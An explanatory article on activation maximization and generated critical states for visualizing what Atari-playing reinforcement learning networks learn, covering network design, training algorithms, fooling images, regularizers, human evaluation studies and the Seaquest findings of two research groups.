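# Activation maximization and generated critical states for visualizing Atari agents

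## Atari agents and the networks inside them

Activation maximization and the generation of critical states are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned about an Atari game. They are meant to show which features of the screen the network responds to, which its score does not reveal. Both create new images of the game rather than selecting them from recorded play. In activation maximization, a researcher usually starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until one chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. To generate critical states, a researcher trains a second network to draw game screens, then searches among those screens for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the reward that the playing network predicts.

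The networks are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its environment.

### The games and what the agent receives

The agents play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, through a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the package, which is built on an existing emulator and gives every game the same interface. The agent sends one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). It receives a colour screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and a reward, which is usually the change in score since the last frame. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. The emulator can also save and restore its complete state, so a researcher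 can return to one moment and try another action.

Most agents do not work from the raw screen. The usual software turns each frame gray, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent frames into one block of 28,224 numbers, called the observation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasons for the common steps. Stacking frames shows which way an object is moving, which a single frame cannot. Agents also commonly choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, which makes learning easier and play faster to simulate. At 60 frames a second, the oldest frame in the stack is then a fifth of a second older than the newest.

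These steps can remove important objects from the agent's input. The Atari hardware often drew an object only on every other frame, and the slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the flicker. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) found in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that keeping every fourth frame of Space Invaders made the lasers disappear from the input, so they kept every third frame instead. Later software merges two successive frames to avoid the problem.

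The screen shows only part of the game's state. The game runs in the console's 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of memory, which Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) treat as the true underlying state in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The emulator also has registers and timers, but Machado and colleagues note that the memory and the joystick input are enough to work out what comes next. Different memory contents can produce the same screen, and an agent that receives only pictures cannot tell those situations apart. The Farama Foundation's current documentation lists the memory as an alternative to the colour or grayscale screen, but the agents discussed here learn from pictures.

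### Seaquest

Many of the findings about these agents come from one game, Seaquest. The player steers a submarine that fires torpedoes at sharks and enemy submarines and picks up divers. Contact with anything except a diver destroys the submarine. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, and the submarine explodes if it doesn't surface before the oxygen runs out. If it surfaces with fewer than six divers aboard, the player loses one of them.

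According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, a shark or enemy submarine is initially worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50. Both values rise each time the player surfaces with a full load of divers, up to 90 and 1,000 points, and any remaining oxygen earns a bonus. A fairly short list of quantities describes a moment of play. JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment*, a reimplementation of the game, lists the positions of the player, sharks, submarines, divers and missiles, plus the oxygen level, divers aboard, lives and score.

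Seaquest is hard because some rewards come long after the actions that earn them. Shooting a shark scores points immediately, but fetching a diver and returning to the surface takes far longer than a second. Bellemare and colleagues tested a program that used the emulator to look ahead. By trying every sequence of actions, it could search about a third of a second ahead, which was enough to collect nearby points and dodge, and it scored 288. A search that looked deeper along promising lines scored 5,132. A learning agent has no emulator to search with, so it has to estimate what lies beyond the next few frames.

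### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary for such estimates. The *state* $s$ is the situation the agent is in; for an Atari network, the four-frame observation stands in for it. The *action* $a$ is the joystick input, and the *reward* $r$ is the number that comes back. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses, and it assigns each action a probability in each state. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

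$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

A common choice for the discount factor is 0.99. At that value, a reward counts for 37 percent as much if it arrives a hundred decisions later. The agent makes one decision every four frames, so a hundred decisions take less than seven seconds of play.

The *value* of a state is the average return the agent would collect from there by following its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in that state is the average return if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the value of a state equals that highest Q-value. A network only estimates these true quantities, and its estimates can be wrong. From here on, "value" and "Q-value" mean the network's estimates unless otherwise noted.

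Mnih and colleagues plotted the estimated value over 30 frames of Seaquest. It jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked just before the agent's torpedo hit, and fell back to about its original level once the enemy was gone. This matches the definition of value, which requires the estimate to rise when a reward is coming and drop after it has arrived.

Scores differ greatly between games, so during training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and many later systems did something similar. An agent trained this way receives the same reward for a 20-point shark as for a 1,000-point diver. A high value therefore means that the network predicts many scoring events soon, but not necessarily many points.

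### The standard network, layer by layer

Mnih and colleagues called their network and its training method DQN, for deep Q-network. They published a larger version in 2015, which became the standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reused it exactly, and a current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still prints it as example code. Every agent in the Atari Zoo, a public collection of trained agents from Such and colleagues, uses this basic design.

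The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up and, in every layer but the last, replaces a negative result with zero. The first three layers are convolutional, which means that their neurons come in groups that share one small set of weights, called a *filter*. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so it has 256 weights. The network applies the filter across the frame, moving it 4 pixels at a time (the *stride*). This gives 20 positions in each direction, so each filter produces a map of 400 responses. Since the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects a shark's outline can detect it anywhere in the frame. Since each filter covers all four frames, even the first layer can pick up movement.

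| Layer | Filters or neurons | Stride | Size of output | Part of the frame that one neuron covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 32 filters, 8×8 | 4 | 20×20×32 | 8×8 pixels |
| Second convolutional | 64 filters, 4×4 | 2 | 9×9×64 | 20×20 pixels |
| Third convolutional | 64 filters, 3×3 | 1 | 7×7×64 | 36×36 pixels |
| Fully connected | 512 neurons | – | 512 | the whole frame |
| Output | one neuron per action in DQN | – | up to 18 | the whole frame |

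The last column gives the *receptive field*, the region of the input that can affect a neuron. It follows from the filter sizes and strides. Neighbouring neurons in the first layer are 4 pixels apart. A second-layer filter spans four of them in each direction, so it covers the first neuron's 8 pixels plus three steps of 4, or 20 pixels. The second layer moves two positions at a time, so its neurons are 8 pixels apart. A third-layer filter spans three of those and covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels.

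These widths limit what a neuron can represent. A neuron in the third layer receives input from a 36-pixel square, less than a fifth of the frame's area. It can respond to a submarine with a shark beside it, and *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a bullet near an alien as the kind of relation convolutional layers can detect. But no convolutional neuron can combine a submarine near the surface with the oxygen gauge near the bottom of the screen, because they are too far apart. The fully connected layer has to combine them, since each of its 512 neurons receives all 3,136 outputs of the layer below. This layer contains about 95 percent of the network's 1.7 million weights.

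### Seven ways to train it

The same network can be trained with very different algorithms, and the meaning of its outputs depends on which one was used. The Atari Zoo contains agents from seven training algorithms.

**DQN** stores its recent experience, up to a million steps, and learns from random samples of it. For each sampled step it compares its Q-value for the action taken with the reward that followed plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, and changes the weights to shrink the difference:

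$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{q}(s',a') - q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{q}$ comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Each output neuron gives the Q-value of one action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for occasional random moves.

**Rainbow** combines DQN with six later improvements (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017, *Rainbow*). Its network outputs probabilities instead of Q-values. For each action, it gives 51 probabilities, one for each of 51 levels of return spaced evenly from −10 to 10, so 18 actions require 918 outputs. An action's Q-value is the sum of the levels, each multiplied by its probability. The idea of predicting these probabilities comes from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). In that paper's Space Invaders example, three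 of the actions made the agent fire too early and eventually lose. The network assigned a sizeable probability to a return of zero for those actions, which a single average would have obscured. The Rainbow agents in the Atari Zoo are a reduced version from the *Dopamine* software package (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018). This version keeps the 51 probabilities and two more of the six improvements.

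**Ape-X** is DQN on a much larger scale. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) ran 360 copies of the agent at once. All the copies added their experiences to one shared memory, and a single learner sampled the most surprising ones most often. One branch of the network estimates the value of the state, and another estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average action. The network adds the two estimates and, like DQN, outputs one Q-value per action.

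**A2C** adjusts the policy directly. It raises an action's probability when the result exceeds the network's estimate of the state's value and lowers it when the result falls short. The network therefore outputs one score per action, which the software converts into probabilities, and a separate estimate of the state's value.

**IMPALA** has the same two kinds of output and learns on the same principle. Many copies of the agent play in parallel with slightly outdated weights, and the learner reweights their experience to correct for the lag.

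**Evolution strategies** treat the network as a black box. The algorithm makes thousands of copies with small random changes to the weights (5,000 in the Atari Zoo), runs each one in the game, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. The network's outputs rank the actions, but training does not make their size correspond to an amount of reward.

**The genetic algorithm** is even simpler. Such and colleagues kept the best 20 of 1,000 networks in each generation and filled the next generation with randomly altered copies of them. The networks' outputs also only rank the actions.

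Maximizing the first output neuron's response therefore means different things for different agents. For DQN, it means finding a screen where one action has a high predicted reward. For Rainbow, it means finding a screen where the worst possible return looks most likely, and for an evolved network, one where the output merely favors an action strongly.

### Marking, retrieving and constructing frames

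Researchers can study what such a network responds to with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a frame from real play that most affect the network's decision. They can also run many recorded frames through the network and retrieve the ones that activate a given neuron most. Such and colleagues did this for a third-layer neuron in an Ape-X agent that plays Seaquest. The retrieved patches all contained the submarine, which matched what they had seen in videos of the neuron's activity.

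Marking and retrieving are both limited by their use of frames from play, where features often occur together. For example, the submarine is often rising when it is low on oxygen, so a neuron that responds to those frames might be responding to the oxygen gauge, the submarine's position or its movement. Constructing new inputs can separate these features and show situations the agent never reached on its own, but the game may be unable to produce those inputs.

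## How activation maximization works

A single formula defines activation maximization. If $x$ is the input to the network and $a(x)$ the response of the chosen neuron, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the regularizer, a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as noise. At each step of the search, the program computes the gradient, which lists how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower $a(x) - R(x)$. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

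$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(a(x_t) - R(x_t)\big)$$

The researcher picks a small step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error. The search uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the input and keeps the network's weights fixed. The standard Atari network takes the whole observation as input, so the search adjusts 28,224 numbers at once. The observation's four frames can end up different from one another, so the result can show movement.

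The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the optimization version in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) generated an image to represent each class of a photograph classifier. Much of the later work aimed to make the images legible. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularizers, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert assembled a method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that researchers still use. They applied it to every channel of GoogLeNet, a photograph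 classifier also known as Inception V1.

### Choosing what to maximize

A researcher can maximize a single neuron or a whole channel, meaning all the neurons that share one filter. Maximizing a single neuron in a convolutional layer changes only the pixels in its receptive field, unless the regularizer changes others. For a second-layer neuron in the Atari network, the receptive field is a 20-by-20-pixel square. Maximizing a channel tends to fill the frame with copies of the pattern that activates the filter.

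Output neurons require another choice. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, without raising that class's own score. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent. If the second score falls to −4, that probability rises to 99.8 percent, although the first score stays at 2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximize the score before the softmax for this reason. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking pictures that way, but they suspect the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimize through.

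Maximizing the raw score for one class doesn't suppress the scores for similar classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that an image maximizing the score for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the neuron for "impala", a similar-looking antelope. Maximizing the probability is therefore better for finding what distinguishes one class from the others.

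For an Atari agent trained with A2C, the search can also maximize either an action's raw score or its probability after the softmax. DQN and Ape-X have no softmax, so maximizing a Q-value is similar to maximizing a raw score. Ape-X adds the same estimate of the state's value to every action's Q-value. A search can therefore raise the Q-value of "fire" by generating a screen with a high estimated value, even if firing is no better than any other action.

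### A filter with four weights

A first-layer neuron with a 2-by-2 filter shows how much the result depends on the limits placed on the search. Its weights are 0.6 and −0.2 in the top row and 0.1 and −0.5 in the bottom row, and its response is the sum of each weight times its pixel. Without a limit there is no best image, because doubling every pixel in an image that excites the neuron doubles the response. The table gives the best image under four limits, with the pixels in the same order as the weights.

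| Rule | Best pixels | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel between 0 and 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 |
| Squares of the pixels add up to 1 | 0.74, −0.25, 0.12, −0.62 | 0.81 |
| Each pixel between 0 and 1, minus 0.2 times the sum of the pixels | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| Each pixel between 0 and 1, minus 0.4 times the differences between neighbors | any even gray | 0 |

Under the first rule, pixels with positive weights turn fully white and pixels with negative weights turn fully black. The picture shows a sharp vertical edge, but it doesn't show that the top left pixel matters six times as much as the bottom left one. Under the second rule, the best image is the filter itself, divided by its length of about 0.81. This image preserves the filter's proportions but contains negative pixel values, which screens can't display. All four rows use the same neuron, so the pictures differ only because of the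 rules.

Erhan and colleagues used the second kind of rule, rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the training images. For the digits, they also tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1, but got worse results. They argued that a picture of what a neuron computes need not be a valid input. That is reasonable if the goal is to see the filter, but less so for finding out which game screens excite the neuron.

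### Deeper neurons and fooling images

The four-weight neuron has a single maximum. Deeper neurons combine the outputs of earlier ones, each of which switches off when its input is negative, so the gradient changes as the image changes. The search can end at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves, although a very different image would activate the neuron more strongly. It can also stall at the start if the initial noise leaves the chosen neuron switched off, because the gradient is then zero. Maximizing the neuron's summed input before the cutoff, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this.

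Erhan and colleagues expected to find many local optima, but nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same picture. One picture can still miss some of what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues describe a face-detecting neuron that responded to both human and lion faces, and note that different random starts often converge on similar images even when a neuron responds to several kinds of input. Olah and colleagues therefore optimized several images together and added a reward for differences between them. For one neuron, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

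A more serious problem is that the inputs with the highest activation are often unrecognizable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent and evolutionary search to produce "fooling images", which people cannot recognize but networks classify as familiar objects with 99.99 percent confidence. The constraint in the first row of the table may be part of the reason. When pixels only have to stay between 0 and 1, even a tiny positive weight turns its pixel fully white. A first-layer filter in the Atari network has 256 weights, and any random variation among the small ones would appear as black and white speckle.

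According to Olah and colleagues, another cause is layers that move their filters several pixels at a time. These layers produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which accumulate in the image. The Atari network has two such layers, with strides of 4 and 2.

### Steering the search away from noise

Several remedies suppress fine-grained noise directly. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, and penalizing it favors smooth areas. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect because it weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. Both also remove real edges, as the last row of the table shows, which is a drawback for Atari screens because they consist largely of small, hard-edged shapes.

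An L1 penalty acts on each pixel separately. It subtracts an amount proportional to the pixel's absolute value, so a pixel stays black unless it raises the response by more than the amount subtracted. In the third row of the table, this removes the bottom left pixel and keeps the top left one. The penalty removes faint clutter but doesn't favor connected shapes.

Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. A checkerboard that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the filters has little effect on average, while a larger shape still excites the neuron after a small shift. Many programs also rotate and rescale the image slightly. These transformations average out any preference for an exact position, which could matter for an Atari neuron that responds only when the submarine is at the surface.

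With frequency parametrization, the program describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. It scales the waves so that fine ones no longer dominate the early steps of the search. This is not a penalty, because every image is still possible and the peaks stay where they were, but the search takes a different route and may reach a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

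Their full recipe runs for 2,560 steps and shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to 5 percent. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used the method to visualize directions that combine many neurons. The images showed exaggerated features of the intended concepts, such as cars and horses, but could still be hard to interpret.

### Searching with a generator

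The remedies so far rely on simple rules about what images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned prior instead, which is a model of realistic images obtained from data. Their prior is a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code $h$, into an image. The search takes place in the latent space of these codes:

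$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert\big)$$

The program backpropagates the gradient through the network under study to the image, and then through the generator to the code, without changing the weights of either network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs.

Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search can adjust a whole object at once. The resulting images looked far more realistic than earlier ones. When generators were trained to reconstruct photographs from the activity in different layers of a classifier, codes from a fully connected layer produced coherent objects, while codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments.

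It is difficult to tell which features of a synthesized image come from the neuron and which come from the generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a neuron for lawn mowers. Photographs cannot show whether it responds to the mower or to the grass underneath, but grass in a synthesized image makes it more likely that the neuron has learned to use the grass. However, a generator trained mostly on images of mowers on grass might add the grass by itself. Olah and colleagues raise this concern about learned priors in general.

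Other results also showed the generator's influence. The images were worse when the network under study had a different design from the one used to train the generator, and animal and human faces came out badly. The researchers had also chosen their settings for image quality, and they found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated its neuron. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how close synthesized images are to natural ones, but notes that a learned prior will inevitably do well on them because it forces the images to look natural.

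### Real patches as the alternative

The simplest alternative is to retrieve the recorded images that activate the neuron most, as Such and colleagues did with frames of Seaquest. For a convolutional neuron, it makes sense to crop each image to the receptive field, which is 36 by 36 pixels in the Atari network's third layer.

Real patches all actually occurred, and they can also show what excites the neuron moderately, whereas optimization normally gives only the extreme. But the top few patches may be misleading. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) examined the "Siberian husky" output of a photograph classifier. The image that excited this output most belonged to the class "dogsled" and contained several dogs, and the output also gave high scores to images with snowy backgrounds. The paper recommends dividing the data into blocks and taking the top image from each, which gives a more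 varied sample than taking the top images overall.

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale from optimization without a regularizer to real images. Unregularized optimization avoids the data's accidental correlations but produces noise. Regularizers and learned priors lie between it and real images, which contain all of those correlations.

### Tests on image classifiers

Supporters of synthesized images argued that these images isolate the features that cause a response. In 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen began testing whether people could use them to predict what a network would do.

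*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of Inception V1 channels after seeing either synthesized images or real photographs. Participants saw images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthesized images, made using the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92 percent of the time with real photographs. They also answered faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the figures were 72 and 91 percent. Experts did no better than lay people.

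Synthesized images carried information, but real ones carried more. Borowski and colleagues defend testing with photographs, even though it favors people who have just studied photographs, by arguing that explanations are mainly for predicting behavior on natural inputs. The same argument applies to an agent that only ever receives frames from a game.

A later experiment tested the causal claim more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked 323 crowdworkers which version would activate the channel more. Different groups of crowdworkers saw different kinds of example images.

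| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 68% |
| Real photographs, or other variants | 66–67% |

Synthesized images had no clear advantage in this task, although they should have had one if they isolated the causes of a response. Choosing the version that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63 percent. The squares had a fixed size, though, so the test could not measure understanding of finer details.

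Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of task with nine networks, 767 channels or other units and more than 130,000 answers. Real photographs helped people more than synthesized images did for every network. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones near the top and bottom 1 percent. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesized images and dropped sharply with real photographs, so neither kind of example gave people a good grasp of a unit's ordinary behavior.

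Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the pictures produced by activation maximization have to reflect a network's normal behavior. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that recognizes synthesized images and sends them along a separate path. They could then make the pictures show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, they made all 512 pictures in a layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

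Few researchers need to worry about sabotaged networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They compared the activity caused by a synthesized image of a class with the activity caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only toward the end. The synthesized image therefore activated the correct output, but largely through different intermediate activity than the photographs produced.

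They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points is not enough to predict its other values, even roughly. For example, swapping the four-weight filter's weights of 0.6 and 0.1 doesn't change its extremes. With pixels between 0 and 1, the best image is still 1, 0, 1, 0 with a response of 0.7, and the worst is 0, 1, 0, 1 with a response of −0.7. But the image 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 0.1 with the original filter and −0.4 with the swapped one. Someone who saw only the extremes could not tell whether that image excites or inhibits the neuron.

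The proof rules out a guarantee, but the 82 percent in the first experiment shows that the pictures can still help. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses about a neuron, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

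## What synthesized inputs show in Atari networks

Such and colleagues applied activation maximization to Atari agents in 2018, and for some neurons they compared the synthesized image with frames from play. Several of the synthesized images suggested what a neuron responds to. A few months later, a second group reported that the technique had produced only fooling images. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because both describe failure with a DQN's outputs, and most of the legible images came from hidden layers.

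### Thirty images from three games

Such and colleagues used Lucid, an open-source library for the kind of feature visualization that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe. Each search started from four frames of random noise. Jitter was the only regularizer for most images, but the researchers added total variation and L1 penalties for some. They tuned the regularizers by hand for Seaquest's third-layer images to make those images clearer. Hand-tuning favors recognizable shapes, so finding one in these images is weaker evidence than it would be under fixed settings.

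The paper's 30 images all come from DQN and Rainbow agents. For each algorithm, it shows three first-layer neurons, four third-layer neurons and one output neuron in Seaquest, four third-layer neurons in Pong, and three fully connected neurons in Freeway. The researchers took the first few neurons of each layer instead of picking the best-looking ones, but in each game they show at most four of the 64 third-layer filters and three of the 512 fully connected neurons. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), a blog post by members of the same group, adds an image for one Ape-X neuron. Neither source includes images for A2C, IMPALA, evolution strategies or the genetic algorithm, so readers can't use the images to compare all seven algorithms.

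### Edges, anchors and blinking objects

The first-layer images in Seaquest resemble edge detectors. A first-layer neuron's ideal input looks much like its own filter, so these images add little to what the weights already show, and the match between the two is mainly a sign that the search worked. Such and colleagues also plotted the filters directly. Some filters in agents trained by gradient descent looked like edge detectors, but none were as crisp as those in photograph classifiers. The researchers suggest that Atari games may be too visually simple to produce sharper ones.

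Patches from real frames were more informative. In a Rainbow agent that plays Seaquest, one first-layer filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen. Such and colleagues found that some first-layer filters detect the edges of the screen, and they suggest, without testing it, that later layers use such a filter as an anchor for locating other objects. An anchor would add little to the fully connected layer, which already has a separate weight for every position.

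Another first-layer filter in the same agent responded to blinking objects, which it can detect because it covers all four frames. If its weights are positive for one frame and negative for the next, it responds when something bright is present in the first and missing from the second. In Seaquest, the submarine can blink before it runs out of oxygen, and the oxygen gauge blinks when it is low. The patches show only that the filter responds to blinking, which often accompanies low oxygen in this game, although the paper's caption calls it an oxygen detector. An object moving quickly out of the patch might excite it too.

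### Third-layer neurons in Seaquest and Pong

The third-layer images for Seaquest contain object-like shapes, combinations of shapes, and parts that blink from one frame to the next. DQN and Rainbow produced broadly similar images. For two of the Rainbow neurons, Such and colleagues also report which real patches activated them most.

The synthesized image for the first neuron contained objects that blink between frames. The real patches showed the submarine blinking when it was about to explode for lack of oxygen. The patches alone could not show whether the neuron responds to the blinking or to something else about a submarine in trouble, such as its position, but the synthesized image suggests that it responds to the blinking.

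The synthesized image for the third neuron was too unclear to interpret on its own. Judging by the patches from real frames, this neuron responds most when the submarine is close to the surface. Its receptive field is large enough to contain both the submarine and the waterline. The waterline is on screen throughout the game, so its presence alone cannot explain why the response peaks when the submarine approaches it.

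In Pong, the third-layer images contained vertical lines and small compact objects. These resemble paddles and balls, nearly the only moving things in the game. Such and colleagues call the resemblance "evocative" and say it needs further study. They report no patches for these neurons, so it is a guess that the neurons detect paddles and balls.

### The submarine neuron

The neuron with the most evidence behind it is in an Ape-X agent that plays Seaquest. The group found it by watching a video of the game alongside the activity of the whole network. Its activation, the brightest in the third layer, followed the submarine around the screen. The real patches that excited it most all contained the submarine, as described earlier.

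Uber then used Lucid to synthesize an image for this neuron, and got a screen tiled with blobs that resemble the submarine. Tiling is expected when the search maximizes a whole channel. When the group fed the image back into the network, the neuron's entire map showed high activation, which was inevitable because the search had optimized the image for that. Only the shape of the blobs is new evidence, because the search used no game frames.

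The evidence shows only that the neuron responds to one kind of object, which happens to be the one the agent controls. The post goes further and describes this as the network learning to recognize its own "virtual body". A neuron that detects sharks could pass the same three checks. The checks also don't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Researchers could test this by switching the neuron off and letting the agent play, but the group reports no such test.

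Judging by eye, Such and colleagues found no comparable neuron in agents trained by evolution strategies or the genetic algorithm, whose activity seemed to be spread over more neurons. Those agents dive to the bottom and stay there until their oxygen runs out, so a viewer has fewer chances to notice a neuron that follows the submarine.

### Freeway lanes and Seaquest outputs

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. Of the three fully connected neurons shown for Rainbow, one produced an image with lane-like stripes. A neuron in this layer receives input from the whole frame, so it could represent the layout of the road. Such and colleagues take the image as a sign that the network attends to critical features of the game.

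Freeway is a poor game for drawing that conclusion. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent can score about 65 percent of the optimal reward by pressing "up" on every frame, without using the picture. In some of Norton's Freeway agents, the active neurons were vestigial, meaning that play did not depend on them. A lane-like image shows that a neuron is sensitive to lanes, but that sensitivity may have little effect on how the agent plays.

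In the Seaquest output image for Rainbow, Such and colleagues could make out features like the submarine's location and the seabed. They saw nothing similar for DQN, whether they maximized or minimized its Q-values.

The Rainbow image is easy to misread because the neuron represents one action's probability of a return of −10, the lowest on Rainbow's scale, rather than the action's Q-value. Such and colleagues therefore describe the image as in effect maximizing the probability of a low-reward scenario. The image could show danger, perhaps a submarine that has stayed too long near the seabed.

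However, Seaquest never deducts points, so the worst possible return is zero, which is in the middle of Rainbow's scale. Training therefore pushes the probability of a −10 return toward zero in every state. The image shows which patterns raise this output, but it is weak evidence about which scenes the agent expects to end badly. Maximizing the probability of a zero return would have been a better way to find those scenes.

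### A DQN that gave only fooling images

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried activation maximization on a double DQN, a close variant of DQN that also outputs one Q-value per action. Their first update rule, which Rupprecht had helped develop for photograph classifiers, smooths the gradient before changing the image. They also tried a total variation penalty, Gaussian blurring, and random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. Every version produced a fooling image that maximized the output but looked nothing like a game state.

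Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that the features the agent had learned are "not complex enough" to rebuild a meaningful frame. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it. A photograph classifier has to learn details of fur and ears to tell similar dog breeds apart, but an Atari agent may only need to detect a bright shape approaching from the left. If the agent's network ignores an object's details, adding them to the input would not increase the activation, so the search is unlikely to produce them. The paper shows the failure with example images rather than ratings or measurements, and presents it as a reason to search with a generator instead. Rupprecht and colleagues also say they could find no earlier use of activation maximization on reinforcement learning agents, so they don't discuss the zoo's images.

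### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

The best-supported explanation is that the two groups maximized different neurons. Rupprecht and colleagues describe their images as maximizing "the class", which suggests that they maximized an output. The zoo's legible DQN images came from hidden layers, and its images for DQN outputs were illegible too. The results therefore agree for outputs, the one case both groups seem to have tried. Outputs should also be harder to visualize, because a third-layer neuron applies a single filter to part of the frame, while an output neuron combines hundreds of neurons that each cover the whole frame. Many unrelated patterns can raise an output neuron's response, and nothing makes those patterns form a scene. But no one has run both kinds of search on the same agent with the same settings.

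The groups also described different standards of success. Such and colleagues were satisfied if a person could recognize a feature, while Rupprecht and colleagues wanted an image close to a real game state. The screen tiled with submarines meets only the first standard, because the player never has more than one submarine. Nobody has judged both sets of images by one standard, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement this difference explains. Neither group tested whether its images helped people predict a neuron's response, as Borowski and colleagues later did for photograph classifiers.

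Rainbow's output may be legible because it consists of 51 probabilities per action, each for a particular level of return. A Q-value is an average, so very different scenes can produce the same one. This explanation is conjecture, because it rests on one Rainbow neuron, which represents an outcome that never happens in Seaquest, and because Rainbow differs from DQN in other ways. A fair test would compare two agents that differ only in their outputs.

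Training time is another possible cause. Rupprecht and colleagues trained their agent for two million steps, whereas the zoo's A2C agents trained on 400 million frames. Such and colleagues noticed that first-layer filters look more random in games that an algorithm fails to learn, such as Venture, so a briefly trained agent might well have less legible features. No one has tested this by varying the training time.

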